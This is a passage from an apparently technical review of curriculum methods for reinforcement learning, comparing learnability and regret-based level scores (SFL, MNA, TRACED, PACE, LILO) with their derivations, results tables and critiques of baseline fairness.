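If the best policy always succeeds, $p^* = 1$ and the progress is proportional to $p(1-p)$. A teacher that always picks the level with the highest learnability is then greedy, since that level has the largest expected gain from the next attempt. Tzannetos and colleagues' method, ProCuRL, uses the score $p(p^*-p)$.

They also analyse a student whose success rate moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $p^*$ after each success and a smaller fraction $\beta$ after each failure. Its expected progress is

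$$(p^*-p)\,\big[\alpha p + \beta(1-p)\big],$$

which reduces to learnability when $p^*=1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. If failures also teach the student something, the most useful levels are harder ones. With $p^*=1$ and $\beta$ a quarter of $\alpha$, progress is greatest at $p = 1/3$. Once $\beta$ reaches half of $\alpha$, it is greatest at $p=0$, where regret is also highest. This fits the strong results of near-exact regret in JaxNav, where failed attempts also earn small rewards.

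In both models, training on one level has no effect on performance on any other. Under that assumption, a REINFORCE student with a success rate of zero on a level would never make progress on it. A learnability curriculum reaches harder levels only because skills carry over from easier ones, and the derivation leaves this out. The greedy choice also doesn't account for which level would most improve performance on the others.

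Tzannetos and colleagues tested ProCuRL on fixed pools of tasks, with $p^*$ set to 1. In one version, they measured $p$ by running the student 20 times on each task. In another, which needed less computation, they used the value function's prediction as $p$. The table gives the average reward on the training pool after a million training steps in two environments where the student is rewarded only for success. In PointMass, the student steers a point through a gate, and in BasicKarel, it rearranges a small grid with a sequence of commands.

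| Tasks the teacher favours | PointMass | BasicKarel |
|---|---|---|
| High $p(1-p)$, with $p$ measured | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| High $p(1-p)$, with $p$ predicted | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| High PLR score | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| None (random choice) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| High $p$ | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| High $1-p$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The student learned almost nothing from the teacher that favoured high $1-p$, which equals regret if every task is solvable. This fits the second model, since a failure in these environments earns no reward. The evidence that learnability works better than PLR is weaker. Measuring $p$ raised the total simulation to 17 million steps in PointMass and 34 million in BasicKarel, and the version that used less simulation was statistically indistinguishable from PLR. The value function may also have been unusually reliable in PointMass, where it was trained on the same 100 tasks repeatedly.

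### Sampling for Learnability

Sampling for Learnability (SFL), the method of Rutherford and colleagues, applies the score to an effectively unlimited supply of random levels. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Draw $N$ random levels.
2. Run the current student on each level for $L$ steps, starting a new episode whenever one ends, without updating the policy.
3. Compute the success rate $p$ on each level and keep the $K$ levels with the highest $p(1-p)$.
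4. Train the student for $T$ iterations. In each batch, a fraction $\rho$ of the levels comes from this buffer, with equal probability for each stored level, and the rest are new random levels.
5. Replace the whole buffer with the results of a new search.

| Setting | JaxNav | Minigrid | XLand-Minigrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels tested, $N$ | 5,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Steps per level, $L$ | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,070 |
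| Levels kept, $K$ | 100 | 1,000 | 8,192 |
| Iterations between searches, $T$ | 50 | 100 | 4 |
| Share from the buffer, $\rho$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The search is most selective in JaxNav, where it keeps one level in 50. Each iteration there trains on 256 levels in parallel, so each stored level comes up about 128 times before the next search, compared with about 13 times in Minigrid. Testing more levels improved results, and waiting longer between searches made them worse.

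With several robots on one map, SFL sums $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the robots. A map can therefore score well even if one robot can't reach its goal, and the other robots can still learn from it.

### Results against PLR and ACCEL

On single-robot JaxNav, with ten runs per method, all methods had similar average success on random solvable levels. SFL did better than PLR and ACCEL on a set of hand-designed maps and on CVaR, which measures performance on each method's own worst levels. Its advantage remained on maps with at most half the usual density of obstacles. With four robots and five runs per method, SFL did best on both random and hand-designed maps.

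The Minigrid results were closer. Most methods did about equally well on the hand-drawn mazes, and SFL had an advantage only on the worst levels. When Rutherford and colleagues tested the same students on mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, the robust versions of PLR and ACCEL did slightly better than SFL on the worst levels.

On XLand-Minigrid, SFL beat PLR both in average return and on the worst tasks, with computing time matched. ACCEL was not included because the tasks come from a fixed database and can't be edited.

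Tuning is unlikely to explain SFL's lead, at least in JaxNav, where Rutherford and colleagues used 60 tuning runs for SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL.

Monette and colleagues later compared scores within a single method, NCC, which learns how often to train on each stored level. On XLand-Minigrid, NCC had a considerably higher solve rate than earlier methods when it used learnability, but not when it used PVL, an estimate of regret. In Minigrid, NCC produced its most robust students when it used exact regret. The evidence therefore supports learnability over the usual estimates of regret, but not over exact regret when researchers can compute it.

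### Where should the score peak?

A success rate of one half is not necessarily best for a real student. Rutherford and colleagues varied the peak in JaxNav using curves that are zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$ and reach a maximum of 0.25 at different points in between. A peak at $p=0.6$ gave the best results. Performance fell slightly as the peak moved higher and was poor at 0.99, where the teacher favours levels the student fails about once in a hundred attempts.

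Giving every partly solved level the same score beat PLR and ACCEL, but by less than learnability did. A calculation shows why the shape of the score still matters. Suppose a search tests 5,000 levels. The student solves 100 of them half the time, 500 in 95 per cent of attempts, and the rest always or never. The mean learnability is then about 0.01, the figure Rutherford and colleagues measured for random levels.

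After ten attempts at each level, about 300 levels would show both successes and failures, and 200 of those would be nearly mastered. A flat score doesn't distinguish these from the rest, so nearly mastered levels would fill about two thirds of its buffer. Ranking by learnability would fill about 90 of 100 places with levels the student solves half the time.

A buffer of 1,000 levels would be too large for this search, because only 300 would have a positive score and the other 700 would be levels the student had always or never solved. In JaxNav, smaller buffers worked better than larger ones. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that in a difficult environment the student benefits from more practice on each level, but a shortage of partly solved levels could also explain the result. Taking levels from a large buffer in decreasing order of learnability helped about as much as shrinking the buffer,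 which fits either explanation.

### False picks from few attempts

A success rate measured from a few attempts can make a mastered level look partly solved. A level that the student solves 95 per cent of the time has a learnability of 0.05. In ten attempts, the student has a 1.2 per cent chance of succeeding at most seven times, and seven successes give an estimated learnability of 0.21. Among 5,000 such levels, about 58 would have seven or fewer successes, enough to fill more than half of SFL's JaxNav buffer. The problem grows late in training, when most random levels are nearly mastered. SFL limits this by rebuilding the buffer, so a level chosen by mistake usually stays for only one cycle.

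With only a few attempts per level, the score can also miss one the student has just begun to solve, as can happen with MaxMC. A level the student solves on average once in 20 attempts has a 60 per cent chance of scoring zero after ten.

SFL also gives levels different numbers of attempts, because it fixes the number of steps and not the number of episodes. The average estimate from $n$ attempts is

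$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat p(1-\hat p)\big] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)p(1-p),$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured success rate. It is 25 per cent too low with four attempts and 5 per cent too low with twenty. Levels with long episodes therefore lose some priority to equally learnable levels with short ones. Multiplying each estimate by $n/(n-1)$ removes this bias, though not the random error.

### Luck and levels out of reach

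A level decided by a coin flip has a learnability of 0.25, the maximum, even though the student can never improve on it. The full ProCuRL formula correctly gives an expected progress of zero, because the best policy also succeeds half the time and so $p^* = p = 0.5$. The learnability score fails here only because practical methods set $p^*$ to 1. Tzannetos and colleagues suggest estimating $p^*$ from the student's best attempts at the level, but the best attempts at a coin flip are all successes, so the estimate would still be 1.

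Rutherford and colleagues restrict SFL to deterministic environments with yes-or-no outcomes. Determinism alone doesn't solve the problem, because the T-mazes are deterministic and still keep the maximum learnability score when the student has to guess.

Mitsides and colleagues propose adding a measure of learning progress, which is how fast the success rate changes. A coin-flip level would then lose priority because its success rate never improves. Measuring progress takes more attempts than SFL normally makes. If the teacher compares two sets of ten attempts at a coin-flip level, their success rates will differ by at least 0.2 about half the time, even though the student has learned nothing.

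If the student has never solved a solvable level, no search will select that level until practice on other levels leads to a first success. SFL can include new random levels in each batch, so the student still encounters some of these unsolved levels. In Minigrid, making half of each batch random worked slightly better than training on the buffer alone, while in JaxNav a higher share from the buffer worked better.

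### Outcomes other than yes or no

In many environments, the student earns a graded return, so it has no success rate. The natural replacement for $p(1-p)$ is the variance of returns on a level, but Monette and colleagues found that in several environments this was high on levels where the student did very badly. Their generalised score for level $\theta$ is

$$s(\theta) = \sigma_\theta \cdot \mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta \mid \mu, \sigma^2),$$

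where $\mu_\theta$ and $\sigma_\theta$ are the mean and standard deviation of the student's returns on that level, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $\mu_\theta$ across the stored levels. The factor $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve centred on $\mu$. A level whose mean return is two standard deviations from the average gets 14 per cent of the weight of an average level.

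This weight assumes that an average level is moderately difficult. Suppose that outcomes are 0 or 1 and that the student's success rate averages 0.9 across stored levels, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A level that the student solves 90 per cent of the time would then score more than four times as high as one it solves half the time. The generalised score therefore doesn't reduce to learnability for such outcomes, and it could increasingly favour easy levels as the student improves. It also still favours levels whose outcomes depend on luck, since random returns have high variance too.

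Monette and colleagues tested the score on Craftax, with ten runs per method. With this score, NCC and SFL both outperformed PLR with MaxMC, which had been the strongest UED method in the original Craftax experiments. NCC and SFL performed about equally well, which Monette and colleagues attribute to both methods using the same score. They also cite Kinetix, a collection of physics-based control tasks by Matthews and colleagues, as evidence that DR falls behind other UED methods in complex environments.

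A later comparison on Craftax was less favourable. Mitsides and colleagues trained a stronger student with a transformer memory and gave each method two billion steps. The student trained without a curriculum reached a mean return of 41.59, and neither SFL nor PLR did better. The steps SFL used to test levels counted towards the budget, so it made fewer updates. The teachers could also choose only the random seed, which changes the terrain but not the rules of the game or the order in which skills build on one another.

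### Learnability as a guide for generating levels

Mitsides and colleagues' own method, DiCode, uses learnability to decide which levels to build on. A language model writes a program that defines a new Craftax level, including the student's starting equipment, the combat rules and a goal. The student either meets the goal or doesn't, so each level has a success rate even though Craftax gives graded rewards.

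The language model creates each new level by modifying an existing one. DiCode modifies only levels that the student solves at least half the time and whose existing variants, if any, the student solves less than a quarter of the time. The new level may then fall between what the student can do and what is still too hard. DiCode chooses among these levels with probability proportional to $p(1-p)$, and it also uses learnability to decide which older levels to replay.

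DiCode reached a mean return of 48.55, 17 per cent above the student trained without a curriculum. When Mitsides and colleagues chose parent levels at random instead of by learnability, the return fell to 46.44. The loss was much greater late in the game, where students trained with DiCode defeated a gnome warrior in 14.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 0.6 per cent with random parents. When the language model could set goals but not change the levels, the return was 42.82. Reshaping levels therefore produced most of the overall gain, and the choice of parent mattered mainly for the hardest skills.

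### Choosing questions for language models

Language models learn to solve reasoning problems by a similar form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Common training methods compare each reward with the average for that question. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing to the update.

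Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, treat each question as a level. They start from the fact that a small training step improves the model's average reward $J$ by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of its gradient. They then show that, for several common methods,

$$\|\nabla J\|^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\Big\|\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big\|^2\right] p(1-p),$$

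where $a_t$ is the next piece of text and $s_t$ is everything before it. The expectation measures how strongly the model's choices depend on its weights. The proof assumes that certain terms are uncorrelated across positions in the answer.

The result limits how much the model can learn from a question, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns anything from a question with high learnability. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking the model whether a coin they have just flipped landed heads or tails. This question has high learnability, but the model can't learn the answer. The bound also stops depending on $p(1-p)$ under the standard form of GRPO, a widely used training method, because GRPO divides each reward difference by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. The theory then provides no reason to prefer a question the model answers correctly half the time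 to one it answers correctly only occasionally.

At each training step, LILO draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest learnability. Foster and colleagues tested it on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The speed-up in the table compares how many training steps a model needed with and without LILO to reach the best test accuracy it achieved without LILO.

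| Training method | Questions | Speed-up in steps | Test accuracy without LILO | Test accuracy with LILO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 2.5 | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| PPO | GSM8K (primary-school problems) | 1.9 | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| VinePPO | MATH | 3.2 | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 3.3 | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed mathematics) | 1.5 | 35.5% | 37.1% |

The speed-ups are smaller in time than in steps, because the model also has to attempt the questions LILO rejects. With LILO, a PPO step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so the 2.5-fold speed-up on MATH is about twofold in time. VinePPO already generates many attempts per question, so LILO added only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second step.

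Other results show where the approach stops helping. As accuracy on the GSM8K training questions approached 95 per cent, partly solved questions became hard to find, and LILO with VinePPO had to search a pool twice as large. Test accuracy stayed below 60 per cent, and LILO did not change the ratio of training to test accuracy. LILO also barely improved Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already been heavily trained with reinforcement learning, although many questions still had high learnability. Foster and colleagues suggest that the model may have lacked capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old questions while learning new ones.

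SFL's buffer did not work for language models. When Foster and colleagues kept a store of learnable questions and refreshed it only periodically, the model overfitted badly, so LILO chooses new questions at every step. A maze generator can supply unlimited new levels, but these datasets contain 8,000 to 57,000 questions, and a model may memorise the ones it sees repeatedly.

Other language-model projects use scores like those in the JaxNav tests. Foster and colleagues note that DAPO drops questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, which amounts to a flat score. They note that Kimi 1.5 samples questions in proportion to $1-p$, which is closer to regret. They also cite an earlier attempt to use PLR with language models, which did not improve on PPO.

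*Frontier Learning* (2026) returns to regret, estimating it from the answers that GRPO already collects. It uses a program to generate puzzle, mathematics and graph problems. On the DICE task it scored 71.8, compared with 33.3 for a baseline, and the gains were largest in long training runs, where the baselines stopped improving. The method also creates new problems by mutating ones with high estimated regret, and ablations indicate that the continued progress comes from this step. The result therefore doesn't show that regret ranks existing questions better than $p(1-p)$ does.

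## Can a better regret estimate be built?

Learnability requires extra simulation because measuring a success rate takes many attempts at each level. Three groups have recently tried to build a better score from data that training already produces. Mead and colleagues look for drops in the student's predicted return, and Cho and colleagues also count errors in predicting what the student will observe next. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how far training on a level moves the student's parameters.

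### A lower bound from the student's own predictions

Mead and colleagues start from a lower bound on regret. Suppose that the environment is deterministic and that $V$ gives the student's true expected return from every state. After $k$ steps of an episode, the student's expected total return is

$$W_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_i + \gamma^k V(s_k),$$

the reward it has collected plus what it can expect from state $s_k$ onward. Another policy could copy the student's first $k$ actions and then act as the student does. In a deterministic environment it would always reach $s_k$, so its expected return would be $W_k$. The best policy does at least as well as this for every $k$, so

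$$\text{Regret} \;\ge\; \max_k W_k - V(s_0).$$

For example, a student turns left at a fork half the time. It reaches the goal in 80 per cent of attempts after turning left and 20 per cent after turning right, so its expected return is 0.5 at the fork and 0.8 after a left turn. Always turning left would earn 0.8 on average, so the regret is at least 0.3. One left turn is enough to show this, even if the attempt later fails.

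The bound fails when a learned value function overestimates. If the goal is walled off but the student enters a promising corridor, the predicted return might rise from 0.3 to 0.7. The formula then puts the regret at 0.4 or more, although the true regret is zero. Because the formula takes a maximum, one overestimate anywhere in the episode is enough to inflate the estimate. Better training would not fully solve this. In a partially observable maze, even a well-trained value function can only predict the average return over the mazes that look the same so far, which is too high for the impossible ones.

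Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA) is the version that Mead and colleagues use in practice. From each step $t$ it looks $n$ steps ahead and compares the highest expected total in that window with the total at the end:

$$\hat G_t^{(n)} = \max_{0\le j\le n} W_{t,j} - W_{t,n}.$$

Here $W_{t,j}$ is the reward from the next $j$ steps plus the learned prediction after them, all discounted to step $t$. A short window limits how large an overestimate can be. The total at the end of the window replaces the prediction at step $t$ as the estimate of the student's own return, and this estimate is less biased but noisier. MNA averages over window lengths with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^n$, as GAE does, and then over the steps of the episode. If the expected total only rises, the score is zero, so the better-than-predicted outcomes that PVL counts do not increase it.

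In the one-decision example, MNA gives a success 0 and a failure the prediction $v$, ignoring a constant factor of $\lambda$, so its average is $(1-p)v$. PVL is $p(1-v)$, and the L1 loss is the sum of the two. With an accurate value function, MNA and PVL both equal $p(1-p)$, so MNA also measures learnability rather than regret. The two scores differ when the value function predicts the same value for every level, again 0.6 here.

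| Level | $p$ | True regret | PVL | MNA without the solvability rule | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

MNA now ranks levels that the student has solved at least once in the same order as regret does. A prediction error $e$ still affects the score. With $v = p + e$, the score is $p(1-p) + (1-p)e$, so the error has the most effect on levels the student rarely solves and none on levels it has mastered. PVL has the reverse pattern.

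MNA can also overestimate regret when outcomes are random. If a coin toss decides the outcome and the value function correctly predicts 0.5, the score is 0.25 although the regret is zero. The lower bound doesn't apply, because no policy can reliably reproduce a lucky toss. Mead and colleagues tested MNA on mazes and box-pushing puzzles, where actions have predictable effects.

### The rule for levels never solved

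Without a correction, the impossible level in the table would tie for the highest score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved, and call such levels "approximately unsolvable".

The rule also removes solvable levels that the student has never solved, so MNA misses them, just as PVL, MaxMC and learnability do. MNA can rank hard levels better once the student has solved them, but it can't direct the student to levels the student has yet to solve for the first time.

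### Building the maze as the student explores

Mead and colleagues also use MNA to train a generator, in a method called Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen). The generator fills in each maze tile only when that tile enters the student's 5-by-5 view, whereas PAIRED's generator finishes the maze before the student enters it. DEGen's generator chooses a tile and makes it a wall, an empty space, the goal, a key or a door. Once it has filled every visible tile, the student takes its next step.

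The generator's reward after each choice is the part of the score that the student produces before the next choice:

$$r_g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2-1} G_t ,$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the student's time steps at the two choices and $G_t$ is the score's contribution at step $t$. A wall that leads to a drop in the student's expected return can therefore earn a reward soon after the generator places it. The generator also makes no choices about areas the student never sees, which would only add noise. The student's random movements vary the mazes, and starting the student in a random place varies them further. A penalty keeps the mix of tiles close to a fixed distribution in which walls and empty spaces are equally common and goals, keys and doors are rare.

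This design needs a known link between the level and what the student sees. In a grid, the program can compute exactly which tiles are visible. Mead and colleagues expect this to be harder in 3D games or robotics, and suggest that a learned world model could generate the observations directly.

### Results by maze size

The comparison used ordinary mazes and mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random key mazes the student can walk around the door and ignore the key, but in all the test mazes it has to fetch the key first. The table gives average solve rates on eight hand-designed mazes, over eight runs per method.

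| Method | Ordinary, 13×13 | Key, 13×13 | Key, 17×17 | Key, 21×21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 0.76 | 0.52 | not reported | not reported |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | not reported | not reported |
| Robust PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | not reported | not reported |
| Robust PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | not reported | not reported |
| Robust PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | not reported | not reported |
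| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | not reported | not reported |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| DEGen with MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The sizes refer to the training mazes. The key mazes provide the best evidence for MNA, because changing only the score from MaxMC to MNA raised robust PLR's solve rate from 0.29 to 0.84. The differences are much smaller on ordinary mazes.

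DEGen's advantage appears only in the largest mazes. At 13×13 it is within about one standard error of ACCEL with MNA on the key mazes, and at 17×17 it ties with robust PLR. At 21×21 it solves nearly twice as many mazes as robust PLR. A random generator is less likely to seal off the goal behind the door in a larger grid, so replay methods have fewer useful levels to find. Training on the larger mazes also ran for half as many updates, which may partly explain why the replay methods did worse there. DEGen took about 26 hours per run on the 13×13 mazes, compared with 7 for robust PLR.

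MNA and gradual maze construction both seem necessary to train a good generator. A generator that used MNA but built each maze in advance produced students that solved only 34 per cent of the ordinary test mazes and 8 per cent of the test mazes with keys. DEGen, which builds mazes gradually, did no better than DR when it used PVL or MaxMC, and usually did worse.

In Mead and colleagues' tests on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto storage squares, MNA did not improve existing methods, although they say that it consistently does. ACCEL solved 51 per cent of test puzzles with MaxMC and 21 per cent with MNA, while robust PLR solved 36 per cent with either. DEGen with MNA solved 49 per cent. Most random Sokoban puzzles are impossible, and MaxMC and MNA are both zero on those. Mead and colleagues suggest that most of the remaining puzzles are hard, so a score that favours difficult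 puzzles helps less.

### Adding transition errors

TRACED, the method of Cho and colleagues, keeps PVL and tries to supply part of what it leaves out. It trains a second network, with a memory, to predict the student's next observation from its current observation and action. The average transition-prediction loss (ATPL) is the mean error of these predictions over an episode, and the regret estimate is

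$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \text{PVL} + \alpha\,\text{ATPL}, \qquad \text{ATPL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} L_{\text{trans}}(s_t,a_t).$$

The loss $L_{\text{trans}}$ is the absolute error in mazes and the squared error in BipedalWalker. The weight $\alpha$ is 1 in mazes and 1.5 in BipedalWalker.

Cho and colleagues prove that mistakes in the transition model can change the predicted future value by at most $K$ times the ATPL, where $K$ depends on how much the value can differ between similar states. They claim that setting $\alpha = K$ cancels this source of error. That does not follow, because the actual error can be smaller than this upper limit. Suppose that $K$ is 1, the ATPL is 0.5 and the model's mistakes do not affect the predicted value. If PVL was correct, adding the ATPL would make the estimate too high by 0.5.

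Regret itself also doesn't depend on a transition model. The student's PPO update never uses the model, so training the model further would lower the ATPL score without changing the student's regret on any level. ATPL seems closer to a measure of how unfamiliar or complicated a level is. In a partially observable maze, the next observation often reveals tiles that no model could predict, and these may be harder to guess when the layout is complicated.

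Randomness raises the ATPL. If one feature of the observation is 0 or 1 at random on every step, even the best prediction has an average absolute error of 0.5. A level with many such features could keep a high score after the student has mastered it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that highly random transitions make the ATPL noisy.

### Effects on other levels

The other part of TRACED addresses something that regret and learnability both ignore, namely whether training on one level helps on others. Let $D_j(k)$ be the most recent regret estimate for level $j$ at training cycle $k$. If the student trains on level $i$ in that cycle, the level's *co-learnability* is

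$$\text{CL}_i(k) = \frac{1}{|B_{k+1}|}\sum_{j\in B_{k+1}}\big[D_j(k) - D_j(k+1)\big],$$

where $B_{k+1}$ is the set of levels replayed in the next cycle. TRACED ranks levels by $D_i + \beta\,\text{CL}_i$ and otherwise follows ACCEL.

A fall in the estimates is a form of learning progress, but the formula attributes it to levels crudely. TRACED replays four levels at a time, and all four get the same credit. The old estimate for level $j$ may also be many cycles old, in which case level $i$ gets credit for everything the student has learned since. Cho and colleagues note that Shapley values, which divide credit according to each level's marginal contribution, would be more accurate but would take too much computation.

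They also had a copy of the student replay the same levels in the next cycle to check whether co-learnability persists. Over three runs on JaxNav, the co-learnability values from the two cycles had a correlation of 0.40. Some of that correlation may come from the general decline in co-learnability during training, which would affect both values.

### What TRACED gained

Cho and colleagues trained students on mazes for 10,000 updates, with ten runs per method, and tested them on 12 mazes. TRACED had an average solve rate of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for ACCEL, 0.45 for robust PLR, 0.28 for ADD (which generates levels with a diffusion model) and 0.23 for DR. Their larger claim is that TRACED needs only half the training. Robust PLR reached 0.65 after 20,000 updates, about the same as TRACED after 10,000. They did not report TRACED at 20,000 updates because success rates in longer single runs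 of TRACED and ACCEL kept rising and falling.

Across five runs on six BipedalWalker terrains, TRACED's average return was 90 and ACCEL's was 50. Because CENIE had no public code, Cho and colleagues estimated a return of 64 for ACCEL with CENIE by scaling their own ACCEL results by the improvement Teoh and colleagues had reported. TRACED avoided the drift towards easy terrain. By 10,000 updates, 15 per cent of the levels in its buffer were challenging, while ACCEL's buffer had none even after 20,000.

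The ablations do not settle which part of TRACED matters more. The table shows average solve rates from two sets of maze experiments. Setting a component's weight to zero should be equivalent to removing it.

| Version of TRACED | Component study | Weight study |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Without transition error | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Without co-learnability | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The transition error accounts for most of the gain in one study, and co-learnability accounts for most of it in the other. When Cho and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 100 in the weight study, so that the transition error dominated the score, the solve rate fell to 0.07. The transition error may help as a small addition to PVL, but it is a poor guide to useful levels when it dominates.

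### Measuring the change in the student

PACE drops regret altogether. The student plays a new level, and the program computes the update that training on it would produce. It records how far the parameters would move and then discards the update. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\big\|\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}\big\|^2 .$$

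The justification assumes a single small step along the gradient of the student's expected return $J$ on that level, so that $\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} = \eta\nabla J$. The expected improvement is then approximately

$$\nabla J \cdot (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}) = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\big\|\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}\big\|^2 .$$

Foster and colleagues used the same approximation to derive their learnability bound, whereas PACE measures the change itself. Yuan and colleagues present the derivation only as motivation, because a real PPO update makes several passes over the data and restricts how far the policy can move.

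PACE therefore aims only at immediate learning progress on the level being scored. In the T-mazes, for example, training on the left-hand maze makes a student that turns left half the time more likely to turn left, and training on the right-hand maze reverses this. Both mazes keep changing the student's parameters, so both keep a high score, although the student makes no lasting progress.

PACE can also score sampling noise as progress. Suppose the student chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the value function predicts 0.5. On one level, the first action always succeeds and the second always fails. On another, a coin toss decides the result. If the student has one adjustable parameter, an update from a single attempt has a gradient of 0.25 on the first level, whichever action the student takes, and 0.25 or −0.25 at random on the coin-toss level. PACE gives both levels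 the same score because the squared gradients are equal, although the student can learn nothing from the second. Averaging over more attempts reduces the problem because the random gradients partly cancel. With four independent attempts, the coin-toss level's expected score falls to a quarter of the other's.

Yuan and colleagues describe the score as deterministic and low in variance, because it requires no further attempts after the update. They acknowledge that the update depends on random training data.

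### PACE's results

The table compares PACE to DR, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL, with ten runs per method. The first row gives average solve rates on 12 test mazes after 30,000 updates, and the second gives average rewards on 20 Craftax worlds after about a billion steps.

| Environment | DR | PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
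| Craftax | 27.7 | 25.4 | 23.8 | 22.7 | 31.2 |

PACE also solved 72 per cent of 51-by-51 mazes, far more than any of the baselines.

These gains are large, but Yuan and colleagues tuned the buffer size, replay probability and sharpness of prioritisation on the same mazes and Craftax worlds used for the final tests, which makes the scores of any method they tuned higher than they would be on new levels. They also report no ablations. In Craftax, PACE also trains on new random levels, as PLR does. Robust PLR and ACCEL do not, so PLR's 25.4 is the fairer score to compare with PACE's. The main text's Craftax summary names robust PLR as the strongest baseline, but the level-by-level results put DR second to PACE.

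### How the three scores compare

None of these three papers tests the scores proposed in the other two, and their results can't be compared using shared baselines. In ordinary mazes, ACCEL with MaxMC solved 86 per cent of the tests used by Mead and colleagues and 65 per cent of those used by Yuan and colleagues. The two groups used different test mazes and training settings. The 21-point difference is larger than most of the gains the papers report for their own scores in ordinary mazes.

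The comparisons with learnability are also incomplete. Mead and colleagues found that robust PLR with MNA beat SFL on the 13×13 key mazes, and they suggest that a final success or failure contains too little information when a task has several stages. In Sokoban, SFL solved 2 per cent of the puzzles. On JaxNav with several robots, Cho and colleagues found that TRACED performed about as well as SFL and better than robust PLR, without separate attempts to measure success rates. They used three runs and about a fifth of the original training length. Yuan and colleagues did not compare PACE with SFL or with Marginal Benefit, which scores a level by how much the student's return there rises after an update, although they call Marginal Benefit the most direct baseline for PACE.

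## What makes a comparison with uniform random levels fair?

Domain randomisation (DR) is the natural baseline for UED because it shows what a student learns without a curriculum. DR doesn't score levels or store them in a buffer, but researchers still have to choose which random levels to draw, how long to train the student and how to test it. Some of these choices change the results more than the choice of method does.

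### Which random levels?

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues found that DR did better than PAIRED when both could place up to 50 walls in a maze. Random mazes with that many walls were complex enough to train a robust student. After 500 million steps, DR and the replay methods solved almost all the test mazes, so the tests could no longer show which was better. Jiang and colleagues therefore based their main results on 25 walls. This made the test more informative, but it moved the comparison away from a setting where DR did well.

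In *JaxUED*, Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) tested both sparse and dense mazes. Raising the wall limit from 25 to 60 increased DR's average solve rate from 0.54 to 0.69 and robust PLR's from 0.46 to 0.66. The two methods differed by at most 0.08 at either limit.

The distribution of random levels depends on how the generator places walls as well as on the wall limit. A generator that makes 50 random placements, some of them on existing walls, produces about 43 walls on average. One that chooses the number of walls uniformly from 0 to 60 averages 30, despite its higher limit. If every possible layout were equally likely, about half the tiles would be walls and the goal would usually be unreachable.

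Where training starts also matters. ACCEL often begins with easy levels while DR draws from the full range, so ACCEL may win because of its easy start and not because of how it selects levels. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, tested this on simulated four-legged robots. Eight numbers, such as slope and stair height, describe each terrain $\theta$, and a version of it at difficulty $d$ is

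$$\theta_d = \theta_{\text{flat}} + d\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{flat}}).$$

At $d = 0.1$, a 5-centimetre step becomes 5 millimetres high. One control, DR-easy, shrinks every random level to this difficulty and does no selection. With the Go1 robot on random levels at $d = 0.25$, ACCEL succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts, ordinary DR in 35 per cent and DR-easy in 62 per cent. ACCEL's lead over ordinary DR is therefore not evidence that its selection helped on these levels.

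### Tuning and implementation

PAIRED's large gains from an entropy bonus showed how much a method's results can depend on tuning. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues first tuned PPO for DR and used the same PPO settings for every method, then tuned only the settings specific to each UED method. They tried 20 settings for SFL, 30 for PLR and 90 for ACCEL, with three seeds per setting. DR has no such settings, so its only tuning was the PPO search, which they call extensive without giving a number of runs.

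This procedure probably favours DR, because the best learning rate for random levels may not suit a curriculum. The run counts are also an imprecise measure of how well each method was tuned, because the searches for PLR and ACCEL covered combinations of settings, while the search for SFL varied one setting at a time.

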